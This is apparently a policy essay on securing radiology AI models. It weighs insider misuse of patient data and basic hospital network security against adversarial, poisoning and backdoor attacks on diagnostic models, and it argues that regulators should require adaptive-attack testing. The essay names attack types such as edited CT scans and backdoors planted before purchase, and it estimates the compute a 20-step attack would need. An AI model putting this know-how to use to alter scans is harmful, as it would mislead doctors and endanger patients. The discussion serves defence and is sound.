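Patient data can be misused without a break-in or an attack on a model. The 2026 case at Weill Cornell, the medical school in New York, involved misuse of patient data in radiology AI research. Adversarial training, signatures and encryption offer little protection against misuse by people who already have access. The relevant safeguards are rules about who may use scans for research, a check that each project has approval, and logs of what researchers copied. Under HIPAA, a US hospital generally needs the patients' permission or a review board's waiver to use records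 for research, unless the data is de-identified.

There appears to be no public record of an adversarial attack on a diagnostic model in clinical use, a poisoned clinical model, or a CT scan altered to deceive a doctor. The evidence for these attacks comes from experiments.

The lack of recorded attacks on models is weak reassurance, because hospitals would struggle to recognise one. A missed nodule on an altered scan would look like an ordinary error, and without a digital signature staff couldn't prove that the scan had been altered. Ransomware is easier to recognise because the criminals announce themselves to get paid. The record therefore shows that attacks on models are not both common and obvious, but it can't show that they have never happened.

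### Should basic security come first?

Many hospitals still lack basic protection. Thousands of DICOM servers are open to strangers, and the known harm came through weaknesses of this kind. Basic measures also stop many attacks on models, because an outsider first has to get into the network. A hospital that can fund only one project should separate its networks or fix its logins before it pays for test attacks on its models.

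The case for testing models now depends on attacks that hospital security can't stop, such as an edited image sent to an insurer or a backdoor planted before the hospital bought the model.

The FDA also advises manufacturers to judge how easily someone could exploit a flaw, since they can't estimate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents. By that standard, a model that fails under a 20-step attack has a serious weakness even if nobody has exploited it yet. An attacker would still need access to the scans, so the threat model has to consider both the model's weakness and the attacker's access.

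Basic security and model testing mostly don't compete for the same money, because each hospital has to pay to secure its own network, while a manufacturer can test a model once for all its customers. Suppose the detector takes 10 seconds to read a CT, and each step of an attack takes three times as long. A 20-step attack on 1,000 scans would then take about a week on one graphics processor. Testing several attack strengths and designing an adaptive attack would take longer and require specialists, but would still cost little compared with a clinical study.

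Regulators should therefore ask manufacturers for these tests now, before more untested models enter long-term use. The FDA could do this by finishing its draft and adding an adaptive attack to the minimum tests. Hospitals can act before the rule is final by asking a supplier for the model's results under attack, including how much accuracy the model lost to robust training. If the supplier refuses, hospitals can treat that as a reason not to use the model on any scan that an outsider could have edited.
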